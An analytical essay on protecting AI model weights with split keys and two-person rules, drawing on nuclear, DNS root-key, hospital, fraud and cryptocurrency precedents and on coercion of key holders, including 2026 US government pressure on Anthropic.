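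Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), copied a large number of secret files and gave them to journalists in 2013. Administrators could access many systems and often worked alone. That June the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the NSA would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators. In August he announced a plan to cut the number of administrators by about 90%, mainly by automating their work.

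The second rule was much harder to apply. An administrator may type hundreds of commands a day, and a colleague who has to watch every one can do little else. In 2018 the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency had still not properly implemented two-person access controls for its data centres and equipment rooms.

A developer's weights key is like Walker's key lists because it can stay locked away between a few deliberate uses. Research on decrypted weights is more like Snowden's job. For that research, Alexander's plan to reduce the number of administrators may be the more useful precedent, because automated work doesn't need a second person to watch it.

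### A quorum with witnesses and a script

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Digital signatures let computers detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, manages this key through a service called IANA.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the device that holds the key. The officers come from separate organisations, and none may be affiliated with ICANN, the ICANN subsidiary that operates the key, or Verisign, which prepares the material for signing. At least three must remain present while the device is active, much as a two-person team must stay with a weapon.

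The device contains the whole root key and checks for three cards, so it is closer to an approval workflow in tamper-resistant hardware than to a split key. IANA uses secret sharing only for recovery, where any five of seven outside shareholders can reconstruct a separate key that protects the backups. The cards for the everyday rule stay in safe deposit boxes at the operator's site, and each officer keeps the key to one box. Every card has the PIN 11223344, which IANA prints in the policy, so the PIN adds no secrecy.

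The operator can therefore bypass its officers by breaking into the boxes. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers the case in which too few officers can attend. The operator first looks for another date or asks the officers to send their box keys in tamper-evident packaging. If signatures are about to expire, staff may drill open the boxes on camera and then sign. IANA has good reason to allow this, because if the root's signatures lapsed, computers that check signatures would reject answers across the internet. The outside officers cannot stop a determined operator from using the key, but they make it difficult to do so in secret.

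Secrecy is difficult partly because so many people know what should happen. Key signing ceremonies usually take place four times a year, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. Verisign sends IANA the list of keys to sign a month or two beforehand, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). At the ceremony, participants match the file's fingerprint before anyone signs it. ICANN and Verisign staff, outside representatives and external auditors attend. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) lists separate roles for an administrator, a controller of the safes, and internal and external witnesses.

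IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) documents the ceremony of 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, California. IANA broadcast it live and then published the planned script, the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras, the signing computer's operating system and the logs, so anyone can compare the plan with what happened. Departures from the script are apparently common. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, a crypto officer who had served for two years describes a ceremony as the first in that time with no exceptions. A visible exception does little harm in itself, and auditors can use the record to ask about it.

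Several ceremonies have run into trouble. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed one by a few days. That April, during the pandemic, officers sent their box keys by courier and followed the ceremony by video, so the quorum was formally complete even though the people whose consent it represented were not in the room. The operator signed enough material for nine months instead of three. Most recently, IANA had to retire a root key it generated in 2023 because the devices protecting it had reached the end of their manufacturer's support, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. IANA switched to another manufacturer, generated a replacement key in 2024 and scheduled the changeover for October 2026.

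An AI developer could copy most of this arrangement, but would have less time to correct a mistake. Under IANA's policy, each signature is valid for at most 21 days and must expire within 180 days of the ceremony. Stolen weights never expire, so a record that exposes the theft a week later comes too late to prevent the harm.

### What a second check achieves in a hospital

Nuclear agencies publish little about how often their two-person teams catch anything. Hospitals provide better measurements, because nurses in many countries must check certain medicines in pairs. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the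 patients' records to find errors.

The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses carried one out more than 93% of the time, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. In almost all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. For example, a nurse might read out the dose and ask a colleague to confirm it. Westbrook and colleagues call these checks "primed".

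Where the hospital required a double-check, doing one had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. The comparison is mostly between primed checks and missing or incomplete ones. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to show how much independence would have helped.

For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check, and they did so 416 times. The odds of an error were 29% lower when they asked, and the errors were potentially less serious. Nurses may have asked when they had a specific doubt, which gave the colleague something to look for. More careful nurses may also have asked more often, and an observational study can't easily separate the two explanations. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

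Double-checking did worse in simulated emergencies. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers identified 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses had discussed the step that was wrong without noticing the error.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, found that good evidence for double-checking is still lacking. Their review cites research in which each nurse leaves responsibility to the other, or a junior nurse hesitates to question a senior one. Interruptions, time pressure and lack of a free colleague also hinder checks. The researchers recommend reserving mandatory checks for higher-risk situations.

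An employee who approves a coworker's request for model weights is primed by the coworker's explanation. A developer could make the approver's check more independent by hiding the requested destination at first. The approver would look up the approved destination in a separate record and enter it, and the approver's device would contribute its key share only if the entry matched the request.

The hospital evidence applies less directly to theft. Nurses look for honest mistakes, while a two-person rule for weights must also deter people who know they are doing wrong. A thief may give up because a colleague will see the request, even if that colleague would probably have approved it. The study gives reason to doubt that a second approver will catch errors, but it did not measure deterrence.

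### How extra people can reduce security

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards can make nuclear sites less safe. An added guard may be an insider who helps thieves, guards may become less careful because they rely on each other, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

The first danger depends on whether the additional people are merely eligible to take part or must take part. Suppose that each employee has a 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights with a partner:

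| Rule | Chance that the eligible group includes enough willing thieves |
|---|---|
| Any two of 3 people | 0.03% |
| Any two of 10 people | 0.4% |
| Any two of 40 people | 6% |
| Any three of 10 people | 0.01% |

Suppose each eligible approver independently has a 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights. Widening the pool from three people to forty then makes it about 200 times as likely to contain a willing pair, even though the rule still requires two people. The 1% is only an assumption, and the thieves would still have to find each other. The Department of Defense manual limits this risk by keeping the number of people in any nuclear operation to the minimum the work needs. A developer that makes every engineer an eligible approver, so that nobody has to wait, increases the risk.

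Reviewers who rely on each other may check less carefully, which can cancel the benefit of a larger quorum. If one attentive reviewer stops 80% of bad requests, but two who rely on each other stop only 50% each, the pair will stop 75% together, even if their lapses are independent. The third danger is that a developer that trusts its split key might store encrypted weights in more places or watch them less closely, making the file easier to reach for a thief who later obtained the key.

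*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by Matthew Bunn and Sagan, describes cases of insider crime. In one, Leonid Smirnov stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992 from the Russian nuclear facility where he worked. He took small amounts at a time, knowing that the facility's accounts allowed for some loss in normal processing. A colleague's approval would have been little help if the colleague had approved ordinary work and then left Smirnov alone with the material. The facility needed to have someone watch him or to weigh the uranium more accurately.

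A thief with legitimate access to decrypted weights could use the same method, copying too little each day to trigger an alarm. The quorum would have approved each session, and every approval would look normal in the records.

Bunn and Sagan also discuss the murder of India's prime minister Indira Gandhi, who was shot by two of her own bodyguards in 1984. They use the case to warn organisations against assuming that serious insider threats exist only elsewhere. The case also shows that making guards work in pairs offers no protection if both collude.

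### Which parts of the tradition fit into a key share

A split key reliably enforces the part of the two-person rule that concerns consent. The rest needs other means:

| Feature of the two-person rule | Can a split key enforce it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can begin alone | Yes, if different people control the shares | Checks on who has access to each share |
| Outsiders must take part | Yes, if every quorum needs an outsider's share | Independent appointment of the outsiders |
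| Both people stay until the work is finished | No | A guarded room and a rule about leaving it |
| Each can recognise a wrong act | No | Training, and tests of competence |
| The second check is independent | No | Separate information for each person |
| Somebody stops a wrong act in progress | No | Authority to intervene, and a way to halt the machine |
| Others can examine what happened | No | A script, cameras and logs |

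Few of these additions would be practical for routine access, but they suit rare operations, such as copying a model's weights onto encrypted disks for a new data centre. Three key holders could meet in a guarded room, each bringing a fingerprint of the approved file obtained from a separate source. They would follow a script while cameras recorded them, and stay until the technicians had sealed the disks and erased the key from the machine. Publishing the footage might reveal too much about the developer's security, but an outside auditor could watch it.

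The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for both dual authorization of critical operations and two people in the rooms where they happen.

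## How much protection is left when insiders collude or are deceived?

Splitting a key stops anybody from acting alone, but it offers no protection against a quorum that wants to steal the weights. A quorum of one security officer and two executives can decrypt them for a thief just as it can for a new data centre. Its members can also do so unknowingly if their screens misrepresent the request. The risk depends partly on how honest the key holders are, but much more on whether they are compromised or deceived independently or together.

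### If each key holder turns separately

Consider the developer with three security officers and five executives, whose rule requires one officer and two executives. Suppose each of the eight has a 2% chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to use their share in a theft, and that one person's corruption doesn't make anyone else's more likely. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

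- The chance that at least one of the three officers is corrupt is 1 − 0.98³ = 5.88%.
- The chance that at least two of the five executives are corrupt is 1 − 0.98⁵ − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ = 0.384%.
- The chance of both, and so of a corrupt quorum, is 5.88% × 0.384% = 0.0226%, or about one in 4,400.

If any three of the eight could open the weights, the chance would be 0.0415%, nearly twice as high. Eight people can form 56 groups of three, but only 30 of them contain one officer and two executives. Multiplying each count by 0.02³ gives 0.045% and 0.024%, close to the exact answers.

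Because a theft takes three people, the chance of a corrupt quorum depends heavily on the 2% chance that each person is corrupt. Doubling that to 4% would make a corrupt quorum about seven and a half times as likely.

### One cause that reaches everybody

A single event, such as a break-in at the company that supplies everyone's approval software, could let a thief use all eight shares. If that event has a 1% chance of happening and the earlier calculation holds in the other 99% of cases, the total is 1% + 99% × 0.0226% = 1.02%. That is about 45 times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the single event.

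Adding people to the quorum hardly helps against such an event. Even requiring all eight key holders to agree would leave the 1% risk unchanged. A developer that already requires three people to agree should therefore probably next examine what those three have in common.

### What fraud investigators find

Ordinary workplace fraud offers a rough test of the assumption that insiders turn against their employer independently of one another. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest global study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Each respondent described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

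| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

If colleagues became corrupt independently, far fewer frauds would involve groups. Among eight colleagues who each have a 2% chance of being corrupt, if at least one is corrupt, the chance that at least two are is only about 7%, and the chance that three or more are is 0.3%. The comparison with the study is loose, because asking for the largest case probably favours groups and because many accomplices worked elsewhere (48% were other employees, 29% vendors and 11% customers). But even half the study's figures for groups would be well above what independence predicts. Groups are probably this common because a fraudster who needs help looks for it, so the first person's corruption helps cause the second's.

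The respondents also attributed 33% of the frauds mainly to a lack of internal controls, and 19% to somebody overriding a control that existed. Overrides accounted for about the same share whether the perpetrator was an ordinary employee, a manager or an executive. A split key would prevent some overrides, such as an administrator switching off an approval step, but it wouldn't prevent a manager from talking two colleagues into approving something improper. The study doesn't separate these two kinds of override.

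These percentages don't transfer directly to the theft of weights. They cover only frauds that somebody discovered, so they can't give the chance that a particular group of key holders will collude. Many of the frauds needed only one person, whereas insiders stealing weights through a sound quorum need at least two. That requirement should make such thefts rarer, but all of them will involve collusion. The typical fraud in the study ran for 12 months before it was detected, which gave auditors many chances to catch it, while copying a model may take only one session. A state that wants a frontier model can also offer insiders far more than a crooked supplier can.

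The difficulty of identifying corrupt people in advance does seem to carry over. According to ACFE, 64% of the victim organisations had run a background check on the perpetrator before hiring them, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying. Vetting key holders is still sensible, but a developer can't count on it to keep the 2% low.

### Why recruiting accomplices is dangerous

People who try to recruit accomplices risk being reported by anyone they approach. In the ACFE study, tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common detection method, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

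Suppose a corrupt officer approaches the five executives one at a time. Each executive has a 10% chance of agreeing, a 50% chance of reporting the approach, and a 40% chance of refusing but keeping quiet. In about 2.5% of attempts, the officer finds two accomplices before anybody reports the plan. In about 95%, somebody reports the officer first.

If only 10% of executives would report a colleague, the officer succeeds in 6.6% of attempts and is reported in 40%. The rule and the key are the same in both cases. A developer may gain more by giving its key holders a safe way to report an approach, preferably to somebody outside their chain of command, than by adding a fourth person to the quorum.

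### Insider cases at AI developers in 2026

There is little public information about how often insiders at AI developers try to steal anything. Companies in general have reasons to keep such cases quiet. In the ACFE study, 46% of victims didn't refer the case to law enforcement, and 35% of those cited fear of bad publicity. A short list of public cases is therefore weak evidence that the problem is rare.

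One prominent case from 2026 concerns conversations rather than model weights. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September behind a television in an executive conference room, where the engineer had no authority to attend meetings. OpenAI concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier. The engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, and first appeared in federal court on 13 October.

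OpenAI said it had no indications that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). Prosecutors had not charged the engineer with foreign espionage, and the government had not said whether the engineer acted alone, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

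Even if the allegations are true, the case doesn't show how often key holders collude. But it does suggest that recordings of executives' meetings could help an outsider work out which key holders are unhappy or how they usually check a request. A quorum doesn't prevent this, because listening to a meeting doesn't require a key share.

### Nine keys, but not nine separate holders

Cryptocurrency companies have used quorums to guard large sums for years, and some of their failures are well documented. The Ronin bridge, which moved money between the blockchain behind the game *Axie Infinity* and other blockchains, required signatures from five of nine validators, which are computers that each hold a key. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, controlled four of the nine. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that in March 2022 an attacker gained control of those four keys and a fifth belonging to Axie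 DAO, an organisation associated with the game. The attacker withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC.

The signature check worked as designed, since the attacker had five valid keys. The mistake was assuming that nine keys meant nine separate obstacles. An attacker who got into Sky Mavis needed only one more key.

If nine separate organisations each held one key and had an independent 2% chance of being compromised, an attacker's chance of getting the required five keys would be about one in 2.7 million. If one company held four of the keys, so that compromising it exposed all four, the chance would rise to about one in 520, even though the rule would still be five of nine.

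Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis decided to require signatures from eight of the nine validators and planned to add more validators. Raising the threshold helps, but any two missing signatures would then block a withdrawal. Sky Mavis could freeze the bridge alone while it controlled at least two keys, and accidentally losing two keys would also freeze it. Giving the four keys to separate organisations would have addressed the original fault more directly.

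An AI developer makes the same mistake if one IT department can reset the passwords on all five executives' devices.

The theft also went unnoticed for six days. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, the company had no proper system for tracking large outflows and learned of the breach when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. A developer whose weights are stolen won't get such a complaint, because copying the weights leaves the original in place.

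### Honest approvals of the wrong thing

In February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion from a wallet that needed approval from at least three signers, even though the signers kept control of their keys. The attackers changed what the signers saw, so the signers unknowingly approved a harmful transaction (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, 2025). The signers all used the same signing interface (Trail of Bits, *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, 2025). An account in *Communications of the ACM* traces the false display to a developer's machine at the interface's supplier.

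The quorum's protection depended on the signers knowing what they were signing, and they did not. No amount of vetting would have helped, because none of them was dishonest. Requiring ten signers instead of three wouldn't have helped much either if all ten had relied on the same screen.

Using separate software for the two compartments would reduce this risk for model weights. Suppose the officers approve requests through one supplier's program and the executives through another's, and each program independently has a 1% chance of being compromised. The officers' side of the quorum fails if their program is compromised or at least one officer is corrupt, which has a 6.82% chance of happening. The executives' side has a 1.38% chance of failing. The chance that both sides fail is 0.094%, compared with 1.02% when everybody uses one program.

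That gain depends on the two programs being truly separate. If both display a request description fetched from the same server, an attacker who controls the server can deceive everybody at once. Each device should instead derive the file, program and destination from the data it is about to approve. The developer also has to maintain two programs, and a flaw in either one can still delay a legitimate request.

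### Drawing the quorum from different departments

The Bybit signers shared a piece of software, but colleagues in one department share much more: a manager, a workload, perhaps a grievance. Requiring key holders from different departments is meant to stop trouble in one of them from producing a quorum. How well this works depends on how far the trouble spreads. The table keeps the 2% individual risk and adds a 1% chance of one shared cause at a time:

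| Shared cause | One officer plus two executives | Any three of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0226% | 0.0415% |
| All three officers turn together | 0.026% | 1.04% |
| All five executives turn together | 0.081% | 1.04% |
| All eight turn together | 1.02% | 1.04% |

Compartments roughly halve the risk if people turn separately. If a whole department turns together, compartments cut the risk by a factor of about 13 for the executives and 40 for the officers. They make almost no difference if whatever causes people to turn affects everybody.

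Requiring a quorum to span departments assumes that the departments are independent, which they may not be if they share a boss or an administrator. The requirement doesn't itself produce evidence against colluders, but it may produce a witness, because a would-be thief has to approach someone in another department, who has less reason to protect the thief.

### Rotating the duty

Fraud examiners have long recommended moving people between jobs or making them take leave, so that somebody else sees their work. In the ACFE study, the 27% of victim organisations that did so detected frauds after a median of 8 months, compared with 12 months at the others. Organisations with these policies may also be more careful in other ways, so the policies may not explain the whole difference.

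Rotation exposes collusion only if a successor notices something wrong, such as a payment with no invoice or an approval with no matching request. For that to happen, the wrongdoing must continue or leave traces in records the colluders couldn't alter. If a quorum exports the weights once and files a plausible reason, its successors may find nothing odd.

Rotation can increase the risk if the developer doesn't change the key each time. Suppose that, after a full rotation, six officers and ten executives have held working shares of the same key, and all kept copies. If each has a 2% chance of being corrupt, the chance that they include a corrupt quorum is 0.185%, about eight times the original figure.

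A more promising version would draw the officer and the two executives at random for each request. The chance that all three are corrupt is 0.02³, or 0.0008%, because the thieves can no longer choose which of the eight will take part. A split key can't enforce the draw, since any valid quorum can combine its shares. A device with its own share would have to run the draw. The thieves could still keep filing requests until a corrupt trio was drawn. With 30 possible trios, a particular corrupt trio has about a 64% chance of being drawn at least once in 30 requests. The developer would have to limit how often people can file requests and treat an unexplained series of cancelled requests as a warning.

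### Tracing a share that somebody sells

With Shamir's scheme, a developer that finds a stolen share for sale can't prove who leaked it, because the dealer also knew every share and could have planted the evidence. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, by Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, aims to fix this. It considers a buyer who offers money for shares and gives each seller a program to disguise their share before handing it over.

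The scheme gives every share two parts. One contains information that only the holder knows, so a dishonest dealer can't frame the holder. The other contains information that only the dealer knows, which lets the dealer recognise the share even when it is disguised. If the developer obtains the disguised shares and the buyer's software, a tracing program can, with some probability, identify at least one seller and produce evidence that a judge can check.

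The scheme assumes that the developer obtains that material, for example because the buyer was an undercover agent or the police arrested the buyer. It also assumes that fewer people than a quorum pool their shares before selling. If a full quorum pools its shares, its members can compute the key, and the authors concede that tracing "becomes meaningless".

In *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem show how to identify at least one member of a full quorum that builds and sells a decoder, a program that decrypts files without revealing whose key shares it contains. The tracer gives the decoder specially prepared files and observes how it responds. But the quorum can avoid being traced by keeping the decoder and selling only the decrypted files.

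Buyers of many secrets want a decoder because new encrypted messages keep arriving, but a buyer of model weights needs only one file decrypted once. A corrupt quorum would therefore have no reason to build a traceable decoder, so tracing is mainly useful against individuals who sell their shares one by one. This still offers some protection, since an outsider who wants a quorum may have to buy the shares that way.

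The developer's rule also needs a scheme that distinguishes officers from executives, and the first traceable schemes handled only thresholds. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) and *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Farràs and Guiot, 2025) removed this limit. *Revisited* also showed that the tracing guarantees of all earlier schemes fail for software that is easy to build. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proved an impossibility result for its most general setting, in which the colluders' software can remember earlier queries.

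Earlier tracing schemes rely on a designated tracer with a private key, who would be one more insider to trust. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tracer with a group of key holders, enough of whom must cooperate to run a trace, and lets anybody verify the result. Its schemes cover only thresholds, and they would be awkward for a committee of eight because some of the people needed to run the trace might be suspects.

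### Paying colluders to betray each other

*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) tries to address collusion by a full quorum, which tracing mostly does not cover. Each key holder first leaves a deposit with a judge, which can be a program on a blockchain. If enough holders then recover the secret without permission, at least one of them gets a proof that identifies a colluder. If that holder submits the proof, the judge confiscates the colluder's deposit.

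Careful colluders could compute the secret jointly without showing each other anything incriminating. The scheme prevents this by requiring a huge number of hashes to recover the secret. Hashes are scrambling operations that one computer performs quickly but that several distrustful parties can't practically perform together under encryption. Someone therefore has to do the work on a single machine, which produces the incriminating proof. An honest key holder can't be framed, even by the dealer and all the other key holders together.

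Suppose three colluders each expect $1 million from a buyer. If the first to submit a proof received $2 million, each would do better by betraying the others and would know this before agreeing to take part.

Colluders can use deposits too, by making their own binding agreement under which anyone who informs on the group pays a penalty. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no scheme can be unconditionally secure against this. The paper's protocol holds as long as the colluders' deposits are no more than roughly t times the official one, where t is the number of shares needed. With a quorum of three, official deposits of $100,000 would withstand private ones of about $300,000. Few employees could afford a deposit close to the value of a frontier model, so most of the deterrence would have to come from the threat of prison and a ruined career.

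The scheme by Dziembowski and colleagues was also designed for a different kind of secret, such as a sealed bid, which stays closed until a known moment and then becomes public. A weights key has to be used many times without ever becoming public. Once a quorum has legitimately recovered the key, proof that somebody recovered it no longer shows wrongdoing. A developer might avoid this problem by encrypting the weights under a new key after every authorised use, but that would mean re-encrypting terabytes each time.

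Neither tracing nor snitching helps against deception. At Bybit, even perfect tracing would have led investigators only to honest signers who had no wrongdoing to report.

Snitching also depends on colluders not trusting each other. Dziembowski and colleagues exclude the case in which one adversary controls a whole quorum, because a single adversary has nobody to betray. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) strengthened the scheme so that it works even if the colluders have help from a trusted third party, but it still requires that there be no large coalition whose members trust one another. For a quorum of three, a large coalition means three people, and executives who have worked together for years may well trust each other that much.

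## What happens when a whole group of key holders is coerced?

Coercion is pressure that makes key holders take part against their own judgement, so it can produce a quorum in a company where nobody is corrupt. Somebody with power over all eight key holders doesn't need willing accomplices, whereas a corrupt security officer has to find two willing executives and risks being reported by anyone they approach.

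Dividing the key between security officers and executives does little to prevent this. The two groups may have different managers, but those managers answer to the same chief executive. All eight depend on one employer for their income, many probably work in the same building, and all are subject to the same country's police and courts. A threat that works on one group will often work on the other.

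### Counting the sources of pressure

A developer can look for this weakness by listing, for each key holder, everyone who could plausibly force that person to contribute a share. It can then find the smallest set of these sources of pressure that reaches a quorum by checking each source alone, then each pair, then each group of three. Ten sources form only 45 pairs, so the developer can do this by hand.

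The table lists sources for the eight employees and for an outside trustee, such as a retired judge who lives in another country:

| Source of pressure | Three officers | Five executives | Trustee abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | All | All | No |
| Company's home state | All | All | Only through ties to that country |
| Armed group at the head office | Those present | Those present | No |
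| Trustee's home state | None | None | Yes |

Under the rule "one security officer plus two executives", a single party could coerce a quorum, because the chief executive and the home state can each put pressure on all eight employees. That would still be true if the company hired more officers or required all eight people to agree.

If every quorum must also include the trustee, the count rises to two, for example the chief executive and the trustee's home state. It falls back to one if the company's home state can coerce the trustee as well, perhaps through relatives or property there.

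Requiring approval from two of three trustees, each in a different foreign country, raises to three the number of states needed to coerce a quorum. If one of those trustees moves to the company's home country, the number drops to two, because the home state can then coerce the employees and that trustee, and needs only one more trustee.

The same list shows who can lock the company out. If a single trustee is mandatory, its home state can stop all access by forbidding it to take part, but no single foreign state can do so if any two of three trustees are enough.

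The count gives pressure from a manager the same weight as an armed threat from a soldier, although the two differ greatly in likelihood and force. It is better for identifying rules that one source of coercion can defeat than for ranking rules that only two or three sources together can defeat.

### Threats to families and armed men in data centres

RAND points out that even minor criminals can extort an employee by finding out where they live and threatening violence against them, their friends or their family. States can do worse. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. An extortionist can also create leverage by persuading someone to copy one harmless-looking file and then threatening to report them for it.

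A quorum helps against a small-time extortionist, who would have to frighten three people without any of them calling the police. It helps much less against an organised force. According to RAND, on the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup the military sent armed soldiers into data centres nationwide and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Spreading the key holders among offices in one country would have offered little protection against an army that could enter every office on the same day.

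Soldiers who seize a data centre can't decrypt encrypted weights by coercing technicians who hold no key shares. But on a cluster that is serving customers, the weights are already decrypted, so the soldiers would need the technicians' help rather than the quorum's. It therefore makes sense to keep key holders away from the data centre and to build servers that erase the weights if somebody opens the hardware or cuts the power.

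Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign state that wants to steal weights secretly. But RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights if their own state's intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

### What an employer can threaten

An employer can usually coerce people without violence. In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's agreement for departing employees barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity (company shares or similar rights they had already earned), which was "likely worth millions of dollars" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

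OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He conceded that the provision should never have been in any document and said he had not known about it, according to the reply quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Days later, leaked documents suggested that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. OpenAI then told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms, and promised to remove those terms from its standard departure paperwork.

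The dispute concerned criticism by people who were leaving, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI used the provision to obtain anyone's approval. It is still good evidence of how widely a single form of pressure can affect a company's employees. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) explains that equity often makes up most of a technology employee's pay, and a security officer's equity depends on the same company as an executive's. The threat could also influence people without the company carrying it out, and the secrecy clause made it hard for outsiders to learn that the threat existed.

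A developer could promise in key holders' contracts that refusing a request will never affect their pay, equity or references. The promise would be more credible if the key holders could enforce it in court and talk about it publicly.

### What the US government did in 2026

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to allow the military unrestricted access. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would otherwise declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt its model. That law lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei refused. In a statement quoted by ASIS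 International, he called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action, according to Fortune (2026).

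In a separate order on 12 June, the government told Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employs. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which Anthropic understood to be a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed but complied by disabling both models for every customer.

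The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

The government did not publicly demand the weights in either episode. A quorum would have been irrelevant to the contract dispute and could not have kept the models available in June. But both episodes expose problems for the outside trustee. A foreign judge who had to approve every decryption would have counted as a foreign national under the June order. It is unclear whether contributing a share counts as "access", since the trustee never sees the weights. A cautious company would probably have stopped asking the judge for approval anyway, and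 would then have been unable to decrypt anything for 18 days. The ban on contractors could also have affected the trustee if the trustee's law firm had Pentagon contracts, because the firm would have had to choose between those contracts and its work for Anthropic.

The threat to use the Defense Production Act comes closest to the case a quorum is meant for. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two demands the government might make. It could require Anthropic to provide Claude without the contract's restrictions, which would leave the weights unchanged, or to retrain Claude without its safeguards. Retraining looks more like ordering a product the company doesn't make, and it is unclear whether the law allows that. Retraining would also require access to the weights, so key holders could obstruct it.

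They might not obstruct it for long. The act carries criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expected a company to comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order. He also noted that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. A security officer who would refuse an improper request from an executive may well give in when the company's lawyers explain that refusal could be a crime.

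### A check on the company or an abuse of power

Some people would see an order from the state as the kind of outside check that AI companies need. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of critical AI may criticise the government or decline its business, but creates operational uncertainty by reserving control over lawful military uses. An elected government also answers to more people than a company's executives do. Anthropic itself wrote in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts, but objected that the June order didn't meet that description.

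Others saw the government's actions as the abuse that a quorum should resist. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the Defense Production Act to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, described the pressure on Anthropic as economic coercion. But it also called government access to models "neither novel nor necessarily illegitimate", and pointed to the European Union, where a published law lets the AI Office require access.

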